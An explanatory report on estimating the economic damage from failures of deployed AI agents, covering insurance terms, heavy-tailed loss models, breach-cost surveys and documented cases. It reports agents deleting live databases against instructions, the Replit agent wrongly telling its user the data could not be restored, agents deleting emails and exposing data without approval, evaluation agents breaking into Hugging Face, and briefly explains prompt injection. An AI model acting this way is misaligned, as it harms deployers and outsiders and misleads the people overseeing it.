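# Estimating the economic damage caused by failures of deployed AI agents

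## What an agent failure costs and how losses are described

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write and run code, change databases, send payments and answer customers. An agent that gets one of these jobs wrong can cost the company or someone else a lot of money. For example, it might pay a supplier twice, or delete records that a team then spends a week rebuilding.

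Nobody knows how much agent failures cost in total. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 487 public records of agent-related events but left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on how to insure agents, know of hardly any public incident databases with exact dollar figures. Estimates therefore also draw on surveys, insurance claims, the longer record of cyber losses, and tests of agents. Most of the terms used to describe losses come from insurance.

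### Agents, deployers and failures

The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work. An agent counts as deployed once it acts on live operations and not just on a test copy. The model provider is the company whose AI model the agent runs on. Often another firm builds the agent on the provider's model and sells it to the deployer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the technical definition of an agent does not require it to be a legal person. An agent has no assets and nobody can sue it, so every loss falls on a person or an organisation.

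A failure is an action by a deployed agent that the deployer did not want and that leaves somebody worse off. Researchers who catalogue incidents define failure slightly differently. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counts an event if an agent acted through a tool and so caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, which includes demonstrations on products already on sale. Kumar and colleagues' registry separates realised harm from demonstrated harm. For example, researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer, so the registry lists the event as demonstrated. Only realised harm leaves a loss to measure. The registry also separates cases in which the agent acted from cases in which a person acted on what the AI had written (36 of the 487 records). If a lawyer files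 a brief full of citations invented by an AI, for instance, that is not an agent failure.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition does not explicitly include lost sales, so a database that follows it closely may miss failures that only cost a company money.

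### Error, manipulation and crime

An agent can fail through its own error, as when it deletes a live database that it has treated as a test copy. It can also fail because an outsider manipulates it, typically through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads and then follows. A criminal's use of AI to write phishing emails is not an agent failure, because the AI is doing what its user wants. Losses from such misuse depend on how many criminals there are and what they hope to gain, and depend little on how many tasks a deployer runs. Trout and colleagues also treat criminal misuse separately. They argue that insurers will struggle to price or control it, as they have in cyber insurance, partly because cover can encourage the crime.

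Plain error accounts for most incidents in the public record. Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents with real-world harm, of which 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents. Kumar and colleagues have 92 records of failures without an adversary, 87 of them with actual harm. But these counts include only incidents that came to light. A wiped database is hard to overlook, whereas a company may never notice that its agent sent a file to a stranger, so manipulation could well be more common than it appears in these counts.

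The two can also be hard to tell apart. A successful prompt injection usually involves a malicious page, weak input filtering and a bad decision by the agent, and Ezell and colleagues treat all of these as contributing causes. A workable test is whether an outsider triggered the failure. Investigators usually need the trace to apply this test, which is the record of the agent's messages and tool calls during the task. Traces are sensitive, so public databases seldom include them.

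### What a failure costs, and who pays

A cyber security checklist for losses fits AI agents fairly well. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, the cost of the response, replacement of damaged assets, fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and loss of competitive advantage. Losses are primary if they follow directly from the event and secondary if they arise from the reactions of customers, regulators or investors. Secondary losses may not occur, but when they do, they are often larger than the primary losses.

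| Cost | Who bears it first | Is it a cost to society? |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring data and systems | Deployer | Yes |
| Staff time spent on the response | Deployer | Yes |
| Income lost during an outage | Deployer | Partly; competitors may pick up the sales |
| Harm to customers or outsiders | The people harmed | Yes, where they lose something nobody else gains |
| Compensation for that harm | Deployer or its insurer | No; the payment moves the loss |
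| Legal defence | Deployer or its insurer | Yes |
| Fines | Deployer | No; the state receives the money |
| Customers who leave | Deployer | Mostly not |

First-party loss is damage to the deployer's own data, systems, income or reputation. Third-party loss is damage to customers or outsiders, whether or not the deployer compensates them. A total should include either the harm or the compensation for it, because including both counts the same damage twice. Liability, the term insurers use, is narrower than third-party loss because it depends on the injured person having a legal claim and pursuing it.

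The difference can be large. *The economic impact on consumers of cyber attacks* (2025), a KPMG study for the British government, surveyed 1,000 people on how they valued three days without online banking. The estimates ranged from £4.34 a person, the amount they would pay to keep access, to £15.14, the amount they would accept as compensation for losing it. Across all the customers of one bank, the total is between £5.5 million and £231 million, depending largely on the bank's market share. The low end is uncertain, because the estimate of what people would pay was £0 when they could name their own price, and KPMG did not use that result. Still, hardly anyone sues over £10, so most of this harm would never appear in the bank's accounts. An agent that took the same service offline would presumably do similar damage.

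Nor does the loss readily move up the supply chain. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, observe that providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning losses that flow from a failure, such as lost profit, and that users go uncompensated. Insurance can take over a part. The insured bears a deductible first, and the insurer then pays up to a limit. For a loss S, a deductible D and a limit C, the insurer pays

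min(max(S − D, 0), C).

In a hypothetical example, if a deployer has a $400,000 loss and a policy with a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit, the insurer pays $250,000 and the deployer bears the other $150,000. Some deployers may also have silent cover, which means an existing policy neither names nor excludes AI losses and so might pay for them.

The right-hand column of the table depends on the difference between a private cost, which falls on one firm, and a social cost, which is a loss to society as a whole. Suppose an agent's mistake drives a customer to a competitor (the figures are again invented). She paid $1,000 a year and cost $700 to serve, so the deployer loses $300 a year in profit. The competitor, with the same costs, gains $300. Society loses only what the move used up, say $40 of her time and fees. If the competitor is less efficient and spends $750 to serve her, the social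 cost in the first year rises to $90, still well below the deployer's $300. Switching does impose losses like these on customers. The literature that KPMG reviewed mentions fees, lost banking tools and disrupted automatic payments among people who switched banks after an attack. Adding up the losses that firms report will therefore overstate the damage to the economy where customers merely moved, and understate it where customers suffered without compensation.

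### Frequency, severity and exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce a loss, such as tasks run per year. Frequency is the number of loss events per unit of exposure or per year, and severity is the cost of one event. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss, the starting point of Trout and colleagues' pricing formula. For example, suppose a hypothetical deployer, A, has an agent that runs 200,000 tasks a year, causes one loss event per 50,000 tasks and does $20,000 of damage each time. A can expect four events and $80,000 of losses a year. Insurers usually judge exposure by a company's revenue or size, which is crude because two firms with equal revenue may differ enormously in how much work they give to agents.

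The $80,000 is only an average. A second invented deployer, B, has one chance in fifty each year of a single $4 million loss. Its expected loss is also $80,000, yet in 49 years out of 50 it loses nothing. To tell A from B one needs the loss distribution, the probabilities of all possible total losses over a period, usually a year. The annual loss is the sum

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

where N is the number of events in the year and each X is the cost of one of them. Both are uncertain. If every event has the same average cost, and that cost does not depend on how many events occur, the mean of L is the mean of N times the mean of X.

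Four main figures summarise a distribution of losses. The mean is the average loss, weighted by probability. The median is the middle value, with half the outcomes on either side. A high percentile sets a threshold for the bad cases. For example, losses exceed the 95th percentile at most 5% of the time. Expected shortfall is the average loss across a given share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Some sources call it CVaR or TVaR.

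### One hundred incidents

Suppose that 99 of 100 incidents cost $10,000 each and the other costs $5 million. The mean cost is $59,900, while the median and the 95th percentile are both $10,000. The expected shortfall, calculated here as the mean cost of the worst five incidents, is $1,008,000.

If the large case is missing from the data, perhaps because the company settled in private, the mean of the other 99 is $10,000, about a sixth of the original mean. Expected shortfall also drops to $10,000, from a million dollars, while the median stays the same.

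Chance alone can make the average loss in a sample misleading. If each incident has a 1% probability of costing $5 million and otherwise costs $10,000, the expected loss is $59,900 per incident. About 37% of samples of 100 incidents (0.99¹⁰⁰) will contain no $5 million loss, and roughly 26% will contain two or more and average at least $109,800. Publicity can also inflate the average. If newspapers cover one $5 million case and only ten of the $10,000 ones, the published incidents average about $464,000.

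### Heavy tails

Real losses come in every size, and actuaries often describe the larger ones with the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a for x above m.

X is the cost of an event, m is the smallest loss that the formula covers, and a is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is 10^a times less likely to be exceeded, so a lower index means a heavier tail, in which rare, very large losses make up much of the total. With m set, for illustration, at $10,000:

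| Tail index a | Median | 99th percentile | Chance of more than $1 million | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,100 | $100,000 | 0.01% | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | $15,900 | $215,000 | 0.1% | $30,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $1 million | 1% | infinite |
| 0.7 | $26,900 | $7.2 million | 4% | infinite |

The medians are close together, and nearly all the difference lies in the extremes. For a above 1, the mean is am/(a − 1). When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the case a = 1 shows why. Losses between $10,000 and $100,000 add about $23,000 to the mean. Losses between $100,000 and $1 million are ten times rarer but ten times larger, so they add another $23,000. Every higher tenfold band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

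A company can only lose a finite amount, but an infinite mean implies that the average of a growing set of records never settles down, because sooner or later a new loss outweighs most of what came before. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) mentions the usual solution of cutting the distribution off at some level, but the mean then depends on the level chosen. With a = 0.7 and m = $10,000, counting every loss above $10 million as $10 million gives a mean of about $241,000, and raising the ceiling to $1 billion gives about $1.03 million.

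Nobody can yet say which row of the table agents belong in because, as Xu and colleagues note, there is no history of closed insurance claims for them. Models fitted to cyber losses are the nearest substitute, but they disagree on whether the mean loss is finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also reports values below 1, which imply an infinite mean. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) finds a finite mean in complaints to the French gendarmerie.

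Losses are correlated when they tend to happen together because they share a cause. For example, a faulty update to one provider's model is a common shock that can raise losses in thousands of deployments at once. Insurers call the build-up of such losses accumulation risk, and they cannot average it away by selling more policies.

### Who needs the estimates

A deployer needs to know the mean loss to decide whether to hand a task to an agent. According to Xu and colleagues, the expected benefit of doing so has to exceed the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. A small company should also look at a high percentile of the loss distribution, because a loss expected once in fifty years can still put it out of business. It can use the same percentile to decide how high an insurance policy limit to buy.

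For an insurer the mean is only a starting point. The premium formula in the same paper is

P = (1 + θ) × mean + λ × expected shortfall in the worst 5%,

where θ is a margin on the expected loss and λ a charge for the tail. Applied to the annual losses of A and B, with invented values of 0.2 for θ and 0.1 for λ, it separates two deployers that have the same mean. If A's events occur independently of one another and cost exactly $20,000 each, its expected shortfall is about $173,000 and its premium about $113,000. B's expected shortfall is $1.6 million and its premium $256,000. (B's 95th percentile, oddly enough, is zero.) Insurers also have to hold capital against bad years, and Trout and colleagues give the typical regulatory standard as a loss that occurs once in 200 years, which is the 99.5th percentile of the annual distribution. For B that is the full $4 million.

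Courts mostly need the severity of a single event, meaning how much the failure cost the claimant. The mean matters when a judge decides whether the deployer was careless, because the case for a precaution depends on how much expected loss it would have prevented. The distinction between private and social cost can also matter. Parisi, Palmer and Bussani (2005), in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*, argue that the law of civil wrongs should compensate economic loss only to the extent that it reflects a loss to society. On that view, a deployer that lost the $300 customer would have a weak claim against whoever caused the failure, although a contract might give it a stronger one.

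Regulators need the social cost of agent failures across all deployers, including harm that nobody compensates. Adding up individual firms' mean annual losses gives the total for an average year, but the total in a bad year depends on how many firms have failures at the same time.

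## Documented agent failures and their reported costs

The two best-known failures of deployed agents are deletions of live databases, one on the coding platform Replit in July 2025 and the other at the software firm PocketOS in April 2026. Both owners recovered their data, and neither has given a dollar figure for the loss. The loss from a misdirected payment would be easier to estimate, because it can be calculated as the amount sent minus the amount recovered, but there is much less public documentation of such cases.

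### Two deleted databases

Replit's agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with it when it deleted the live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it using the platform's rollback function.

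The only dollar figure that circulates with this case is the price of using Replit before the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post from the day before the trouble began, in which Lemkin counted $607.70 in usage charges on top of a $25 monthly plan. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund but named no amount, and a refund only moves money from Replit to Lemkin. The actual loss would be the hours Lemkin spent on the problem, plus anything the application would have earned in the meantime. The agent's claim that it had destroyed "months of work" doesn't help estimate this loss, because Lemkin had first tried the platform only a week or so earlier.

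PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the firm's live database and its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes drivers arriving on a Saturday morning to collect cars from companies that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Resolving the mismatch with the payment system was going to take weeks. Crane had also contacted lawyers but did not give a monetary figure.

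All this was before the outcome was known. Writing for Railway, which hosted the database, Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had since recovered the database and that the customer had all its data again. Railway had a motive to say so, because Crane blamed it at least as much as the agent, but Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

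Later accounts often omit that the data was recovered. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that the backups were lost and doesn't mention the recovery. Xu and colleagues cite Crane's post directly after a sentence about irreversible loss. An analyst who relied on these accounts would estimate the cost of permanently losing three months of bookings, when most of the actual cost was probably a few days of frantic work.

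A rough calculation, using only invented inputs, illustrates how much customers' losses and data recovery can affect the total. Suppose 40 of PocketOS's rental-company customers each spent 12 staff hours on the emergency at $30 an hour, and PocketOS spent 60 hours at $100 an hour. The total would be $20,400, of which $14,400 would fall on the customers and not appear in PocketOS's accounts. If the data had stayed lost and each rental company had needed another 40 hours to rebuild its records, the total would have been $68,400, more than three times as much.

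Crane's post also mentions a "$57K CMS deletion incident" as an earlier failure of Cursor's product. A CMS, or content management system, is the software behind a website's pages. The $57,000 looks like an ordinary bill. The software company Sentry wrote that Cursor had spent nearly that much on its CMS in one year, and Cursor's *Refactoring Legacy Codebases* describes how the company deliberately moved its website off a CMS, using agents, in three days, for $260 and without downtime. The match may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the post describes a project that saved money as a $57,000 loss.

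CX Today's *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* mentions two agent failures at Meta but gives no cost for either. In one, an agent exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who were not authorised to see it. In the other, an agent deleted emails without approval. The cost of the data exposure could have been small or very large, depending on whose data it was and whether Meta had to notify anyone.

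### Awards and claims in court

Court cases produce dollar figures, but the two that people cite most often concern AI that was not acting as an agent. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812. About C$651 of that was damages, and the rest was interest and tribunal fees. The chatbot only supplied information, and the passenger acted on it.

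The award is small because the overcharge on one passenger's travel was small. It excludes what Air Canada spent defending the case, which may well have been more than C$812, and any losses to other passengers who got the same wrong answer and never complained.

The other case involves much larger figures. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in a state court (*Summons*, 2025) over AI-generated search results that contained false claims about the company and the state's attorney general. The company says it lost $25 million in sales during 2024 and wants more than $110 million in damages, PPC Land reported. Neither figure is a court's finding or a sum that Google has agreed to pay.

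One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract with Wolf River after reading the false claims. The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Futurism's *Pants on Fire*, thought the company had proof of lost business that people suing for libel usually lack. But the company's loss is only the profit it would have made on the lost sales. If the full $25 million in lost sales is right and the company would have kept 15% of it (an invented margin), it lost $3.75 million that year. The cost to society would be lower still, because competitors presumably installed some of those panels.

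So none of the dollar figures attached to these cases measures what an agent's failure cost:

| Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $607.70 | Lemkin's Replit usage before the deletion | Service charge |
| $57,000 | Possibly Cursor's CMS bill for a year | Cited by Crane as an incident, origin unclear |
| C$812 | Damages, interest and fees for one Air Canada passenger | Ordered by a tribunal |
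| $150,000 | One cancelled Wolf River contract | Claimed |
| $25 million | Wolf River's lost sales in 2024 | Claimed |
| Over $110 million | Damages Wolf River wants from Google | Claimed |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) follows the disclosures by AI companies that came afterward. The agents were not working for a deployer, so this was not a failure of a deployed agent in the usual sense. But Hugging Face, an outside party, still bore costs, presumably mostly staff time spent investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. No reliable total is available.

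OpenAI also faces legal costs. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", Los Angeles Times, November 2026). In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the Trump administration's support for legal liability to lead to conflicts over who pays.

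Whether to count the break-in depends on the purpose of the estimate. A retailer that wants to know how much its customer service agent's failures might cost should leave it out, because the retailer doesn't run hacking tests. A regulator adding up all the harm from agents should include it. The regulator would then also have to count evaluation runs as exposure, because dividing a failure that happened in a test by the number of commercial tasks makes commercial agents look more dangerous than they are.

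### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database groups press reports about the same event into one entry, with a title, a date, a short description, the organisations involved and links to the articles. The PocketOS entry is based on three reports and mentions that Railway helped to recover the data. The Replit entry is based on five, and its title still ends with "Leading to Loss of Production Data", even though the linked Register article reports that the rollback worked. Neither description includes a cost.

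The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor sorts incidents by industry, by who was affected and by type of harm, and uses AI to write the summaries. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classifies the harm as economic and reputational but does not give its size. Some details are also unreliable. The entry lists real estate as one of the industries involved, though PocketOS mainly serves car rental companies, and it still refers to significant data loss. It gives the length of the outage as 30 hours, but in Crane's post that is the time since the deletion, and by then customers were already working again from the old backup. Crane did not give the length of the outage itself, which would be needed to estimate lost income.

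*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND, covers 713 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and 249 generative AI lawsuits from a separate litigation database. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that 599 of the incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Agent failures can only be some of the remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, concludes that companies that only deploy AI barely appear in the data so far.

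The 84% is a share of events, not of losses. One deepfake may cost nobody anything, while another cost the engineering firm Arup $25.6 million, a figure that Infosecurity Magazine cites. The Arup loss came from a crime and not an agent failure, and its exact amount is known because the criminals took the money by bank transfer, which leaves a record. After a database is deleted, someone has to add up the hours and lost income to find the cost, and hardly anyone does so in public.

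The databases depend on press reports, which mostly appear in the first few days, before the deployer knows what the failure cost. Deployers generally have no duty to publish the figure later. The OECD built its tracker to give policymakers evidence for safer AI, and the type of harm may be enough for that without a cost figure. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, as American securities rules already do for cyber incidents. For other incidents, they propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, and a database in which insurers pool their records. The pooled insurance records would probably improve cost estimates the most, because an insurer has to establish the size of a loss before paying it.

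### Incidents relative to use

A count of incidents cannot show whether AI is becoming more or less reliable, because use is growing as well. In an appendix to their report, Trout and colleagues therefore built one index of incidents and another of usage, and divided the first by the second. They found that incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025 and usage by about 350%. Growth of 100% means multiplying by 2 and growth of 350% means multiplying by 4.5, so over the two years:

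incidents: 2 × 2 = 4

usage: 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25

ratio: 4 / 20.25 ≈ 0.20

The number of incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, while the number of incidents quadrupled.

The growth rates are plausible. Trout and colleagues put the growth in companies' spending on frontier AI at over 300% in 2025, similar to the growth in their usage index. The insurance broker WTW puts growth in incidents lower, at about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026). The periods differ, but using 50% in the same calculation gives a fall of 89%.

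Trout and colleagues discuss biases in both indexes and whether the indexes measure what they are meant to. They also recalculate the result with one or two of the component series left out, to test whether it depends on a single source. That test cannot detect a bias that all the sources share, most obviously that they all miss unreported incidents. Underreporting could explain the whole 80% fall only if the share of incidents that become public had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, for example from 10% to 2%. That is a large drop for two years, but it is possible if editors have lost interest in routine AI mistakes. If press attention grew instead, the true fall was larger than 80%.

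The unit of usage matters just as much, because some of the growth may have come from longer tasks rather than more tasks. If the work per task doubled each year (a hypothetical rate), the number of tasks grew by a factor of only 2.25 a year, and incidents per task fell by about 21%. The index also covers all frontier AI, including chatbots, so the failure rate of agents could have changed differently.

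Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful death suits of 2025. If the average cost of an incident had risen fivefold over the same two years, the expected loss per unit of use would be about where it started, despite the fall in frequency. Nobody can rule that out without cost data.

The lead author and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. Others work for insurers, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Romanosky co-wrote both this report and the RAND study, so the two are not fully independent. A company that sells AI insurance benefits if customers believe agents can cause terrible losses and if its investors and reinsurers believe the risk is manageable. A falling incident rate combined with rising severity supports both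 beliefs. These incentives are a good reason for someone without a stake in the market to rebuild the index, though they don't make it wrong.

### Which failures become public

Lemkin and Crane are both founders, so they could decide for themselves to publish what had happened. Crane ended the post by inviting reporters to get in touch. A bank employee who posted about the same mistake by the bank's agent would probably be fired. The public cases therefore lean towards small technology companies and coding agents, and they may provide little information about agents that process insurance claims or pay invoices in large firms.

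Publicity may change how much a failure costs. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume of data through the same kind of command. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent gave the command, and the customer may have recovered the data later. Crane, however, had complained publicly to Railway's chief executive, and PocketOS recovered all its data. If public complaints help victims recover their data, well-known failures will appear less costly than obscure ones of the same kind.

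Many failures go unnoticed. An agent that applies the wrong discount to one order in a thousand may do so for months, and the deployer will see only a slightly lower margin. The public counts can't be used to estimate how many such cases there are. Kumar and colleagues' registry lists 87 agent failures that caused actual harm without an adversary. If one failure in 100 becomes public, the true number is 8,700, and if one in 10,000 does, it is 870,000. Both rates are invented, and no existing data would show which is closer to the truth.

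Deployers and their insurers know about some losses but don't record them as AI losses. Allianz said in November 2026 that many AI losses end up under cyber, directors' liability or product liability (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). This happens partly because employees use AI tools without approval or documentation, so nobody can trace the tool's part in the loss afterwards.

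Confidential settlements probably remove the larger liability cases from the public record. A deployer that has done a customer serious damage has good reason to settle in exchange for confidentiality, while a dispute over a few hundred dollars is hardly worth a confidentiality agreement. The public cases that remain are small awards, like the one against Air Canada, and large unproven demands, like Wolf River's. Insurers would most like to see the settlements that fall between the two.

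Invented cases, by contrast, inflate damage estimates. Some companies that sell safeguards for agents publish blog posts that give an exact loss for an incident but no source a reader could check. These stories can spread quickly because writers on this subject need dollar figures and few exist. Before using a figure, an analyst should trace it to the deployer, a court, a regulator or an insurer, and check what it measures. Lemkin's $607.70 can be traced to such a source, but it does not measure the damage caused by the failure.

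## Survey estimates of the cost of a data breach

Hardly anyone publishes what an agent failure cost, so an estimate might use the cost of a data breach, which companies report on every year, as a stand-in. IBM sponsors and publishes the best-known survey, and the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, does the interviews. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before.

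IBM defines a breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk. An agent can cause one, for example by emailing a customer list to the wrong supplier. Paying an invoice twice is not a breach, and deleting a database without exposing its contents probably isn't either. The survey therefore covers only some agent failures, but its problems are still worth examining because anyone who asks companies about their agent losses will face the same ones.

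### How IBM and Ponemon arrive at the average

Ponemon recruits organisations that have recently had a breach. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations worldwide that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). Ponemon recruits a new sample each year but tries to match earlier ones by industry, headcount, geography and size of breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* describes the procedure in detail, and the 2026 edition appears to use the same one.

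Ponemon interviews about six people at each organisation, 3,558 in all for 2026. They include chief executives, finance heads, IT staff and security managers who know about the breach and what it cost. The interviewers go through a fixed list of activities under four headings:

| Heading | What it includes | Average in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Forensic investigation, audits, crisis management, reports to the board | $1.47 million |
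| Lost business | Downtime, lost customers, the cost of winning new ones, damage to reputation | $1.38 million |
| Post-breach response | Help desk, credit monitoring, new accounts or cards, legal costs, discounts, fines | $1.20 million |
| Notification | Letters, emails and calls to the people affected, dealings with regulators | $0.39 million |

The four amounts add up to $4.44 million, the overall average for that year. In 2026, detection and escalation together with lost business made up 63% of the total, according to IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

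For each category, the interviewee marks a point on a number line instead of naming an exact amount. IBM says this preserves confidentiality and gets more people to answer. The interviewee then gives a separate estimate of indirect and opportunity costs. Direct costs are payments such as forensic experts' fees, while indirect costs include the company's own staff time and the value of lost customers. The researchers check each questionnaire for consistency, but IBM doesn't describe any check against invoices or ledgers.

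The Ponemon Institute leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches included in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records. In its 2011 American study, it explained that breaches of more than 100,000 records are not representative of most breaches and "would skew the results".

The published global figure is a plain average over the organisations that took part. The 2025 report gives each country's average cost and its share of the sample, and weighting the costs by those shares gives exactly the published $4.44 million. The global average therefore depends on where Ponemon recruits. American organisations made up 11% of the sample and had an average cost of $10.22 million, compared with $1.22 million in Brazil. If 20% of the sample had been American, and the other countries' shares had shrunk in proportion, the global average would have been about $5 million even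 if no breach had cost more. That difference is as large as the rise reported for 2026. Ponemon tries to keep the mix stable, so a shift like this is unlikely to explain the rise, but the figure is not the average cost of the world's breaches.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* has also long given a cost per record, which was $169 in the 2024 edition. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) gives British averages of £3.13 million and 29,870 records per breach. Dividing the two gives a rough national figure of about £105 per record for 2026.

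### Who takes part, and who pays for the survey

IBM acknowledges that its sample isn't scientific, so margins of error and confidence intervals don't apply. Nobody has tested whether the organisations that declined to take part had different costs. IBM also believes that the sample leans towards organisations with mature privacy or security programmes. This could lower or raise the average, because such organisations may contain a breach sooner but probably also notice and record more of its costs.

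Outsiders were complaining about how Ponemon selected organisations as early as 2011, when the security specialist Adam Shostack examined an American edition of the survey in *A critique of Ponemon Institute methodology for "churn"* (Shostack + Friends). Ponemon had picked 126 of the hundreds of organisations that had a breach, without explaining how, and 45 of them had responded. Shostack thought the response rate might be decent, but it means little without knowing how Ponemon chose the 126.

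Small changes from year to year are therefore hard to interpret. IBM credited AI-powered defences for the 9% fall in the 2025 average, and a year later the average rose by 12%. Either change may be real, or may have occurred because Ponemon recruited a different set of firms. Jay Jacobs, a data scientist, analysed the individual American cases for 2013 and 2014, when the published cost per record rose from $188 to $201. His *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach* (Data Driven Security, 2014) reports no statistically significant difference between the two years.

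Figures for single industries are even less reliable. Healthcare, for example, made up 2% of the 2025 sample, or about a dozen organisations. It has had the highest average cost for 14 years running, so that ranking is probably right. The reported fall in its average from $9.77 million to $7.42 million is less certain, because two or three unusual breaches could produce it.

Rich Mogull of the security research firm Securosis attacked an early edition of the survey in *Why the "$182 Per Record" Lost Number is Garbage* (2007), partly because two companies that sold data security products had sponsored it. IBM, a later sponsor, also sells security products. Mogull also thought that managers who want a bigger security budget will exaggerate the cost, managers who fear blame will play it down, and listed companies that have to report a figure will tend to guess high. There is no particular reason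 to expect these biases to cancel out.

Sponsorship doesn't show that $4.99 million is too high, but it is a better reason to doubt findings that would lead someone to buy something. IBM reports "cost savings" of $1.93 million for organisations that make extensive use of AI and automation in security. This is a difference between two groups of organisations, and those that buy such tools probably differ in other ways, such as in how many skilled staff they have. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review of cost studies by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, similarly warns that vendors of tools that find software flaws tend to overstate how likely and how severe the consequences are.

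### Lost customers

Shostack objected mainly that the survey doesn't measure lost customers. The edition in question reported that 3.7% of affected customers had left because of the breach, up from 3.6%, but Ponemon had asked managers to estimate how many customers "will most likely terminate their relationship". Shostack also asked what Ponemon counted as normal turnover. If a company loses anywhere between 5% and 15% of its customers in an ordinary year (an invented range), its managers can hardly tell whether another 3.7% left because of a breach.

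Mogull was even more doubtful about damage to reputation. Consumers regularly tell pollsters they would leave a company that lost their data, but in Mogull's view they almost never do, because they don't believe its competitors are any safer.

In *Another critique of Ponemon's method for estimating 'cost of data breach'*, a second writer on the Shostack + Friends blog, whom commenters call Russell, explains that Ponemon turned these estimates into money by multiplying the share of affected customers who leave by the lifetime value of a customer. Lifetime value is the profit a company expects from a customer over the whole relationship, discounted to today's money. Russell had calculated it for a business unit, and thought that almost nobody could have guessed the figure without reading the resulting reports, and that guesses might be wrong by a factor of ten.

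Smaller errors also distort the estimate, because the calculation multiplies them. In an invented example, a breach affects 30,000 customers, and a security manager guesses that 4% will leave and that each is worth $1,000. The estimated lost business is $1.2 million. If the true values are 2% and $500, the actual loss is $300,000. Each guess is twice the true value, so the estimate is four times the actual loss.

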